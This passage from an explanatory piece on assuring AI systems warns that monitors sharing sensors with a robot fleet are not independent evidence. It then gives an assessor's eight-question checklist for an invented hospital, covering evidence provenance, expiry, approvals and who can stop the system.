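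Separate software doesn't make the evidence independent either. If a monitor uses the same camera as the robot, a dirty lens misleads both. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) considers systems that help produce the evidence about themselves, and recommends tracking generated evidence, delegated authority and the events that invalidate earlier results. The fleet's developer could label each item in the case with its origin. The labels would show that only the pharmacy records and patients' reports came from neither the robots nor the developer.

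### An assessor's checklist

An assessor who visits the invented hospital on a Wednesday morning could ask the following questions.

1. Which version does each piece of evidence describe? Tuesday's delivery counts, for example, describe Tuesday's policy.
2. What else has changed since someone collected the evidence? A lift may have closed, or the ward may have given up its reserve of medicines.
3. Which expectations have no measure? If the case has a figure for E2 that comes only from the robots' logs, the assessor should ask what it really measures.
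4. Which measurement would overturn each claim, and when did that last happen? If no claim has failed in a year of nightly changes, the thresholds may be too loose.
5. Who produced the evidence, and who could have changed it? The assessor should look for at least one source per expectation outside the developer's control.
6. What happens to a claim when its evidence expires? It should become unsupported until someone renews the evidence. In a neglected case, the old result simply stays in place.
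7. Which change would require a new approval, and who decides whether it has occurred? The developer shouldn't be the only one to judge.
8. Who can stop the system, and have they ever done it? The assessor should put this question to the nurse on night duty as well as to the manager, and ask her to show how.
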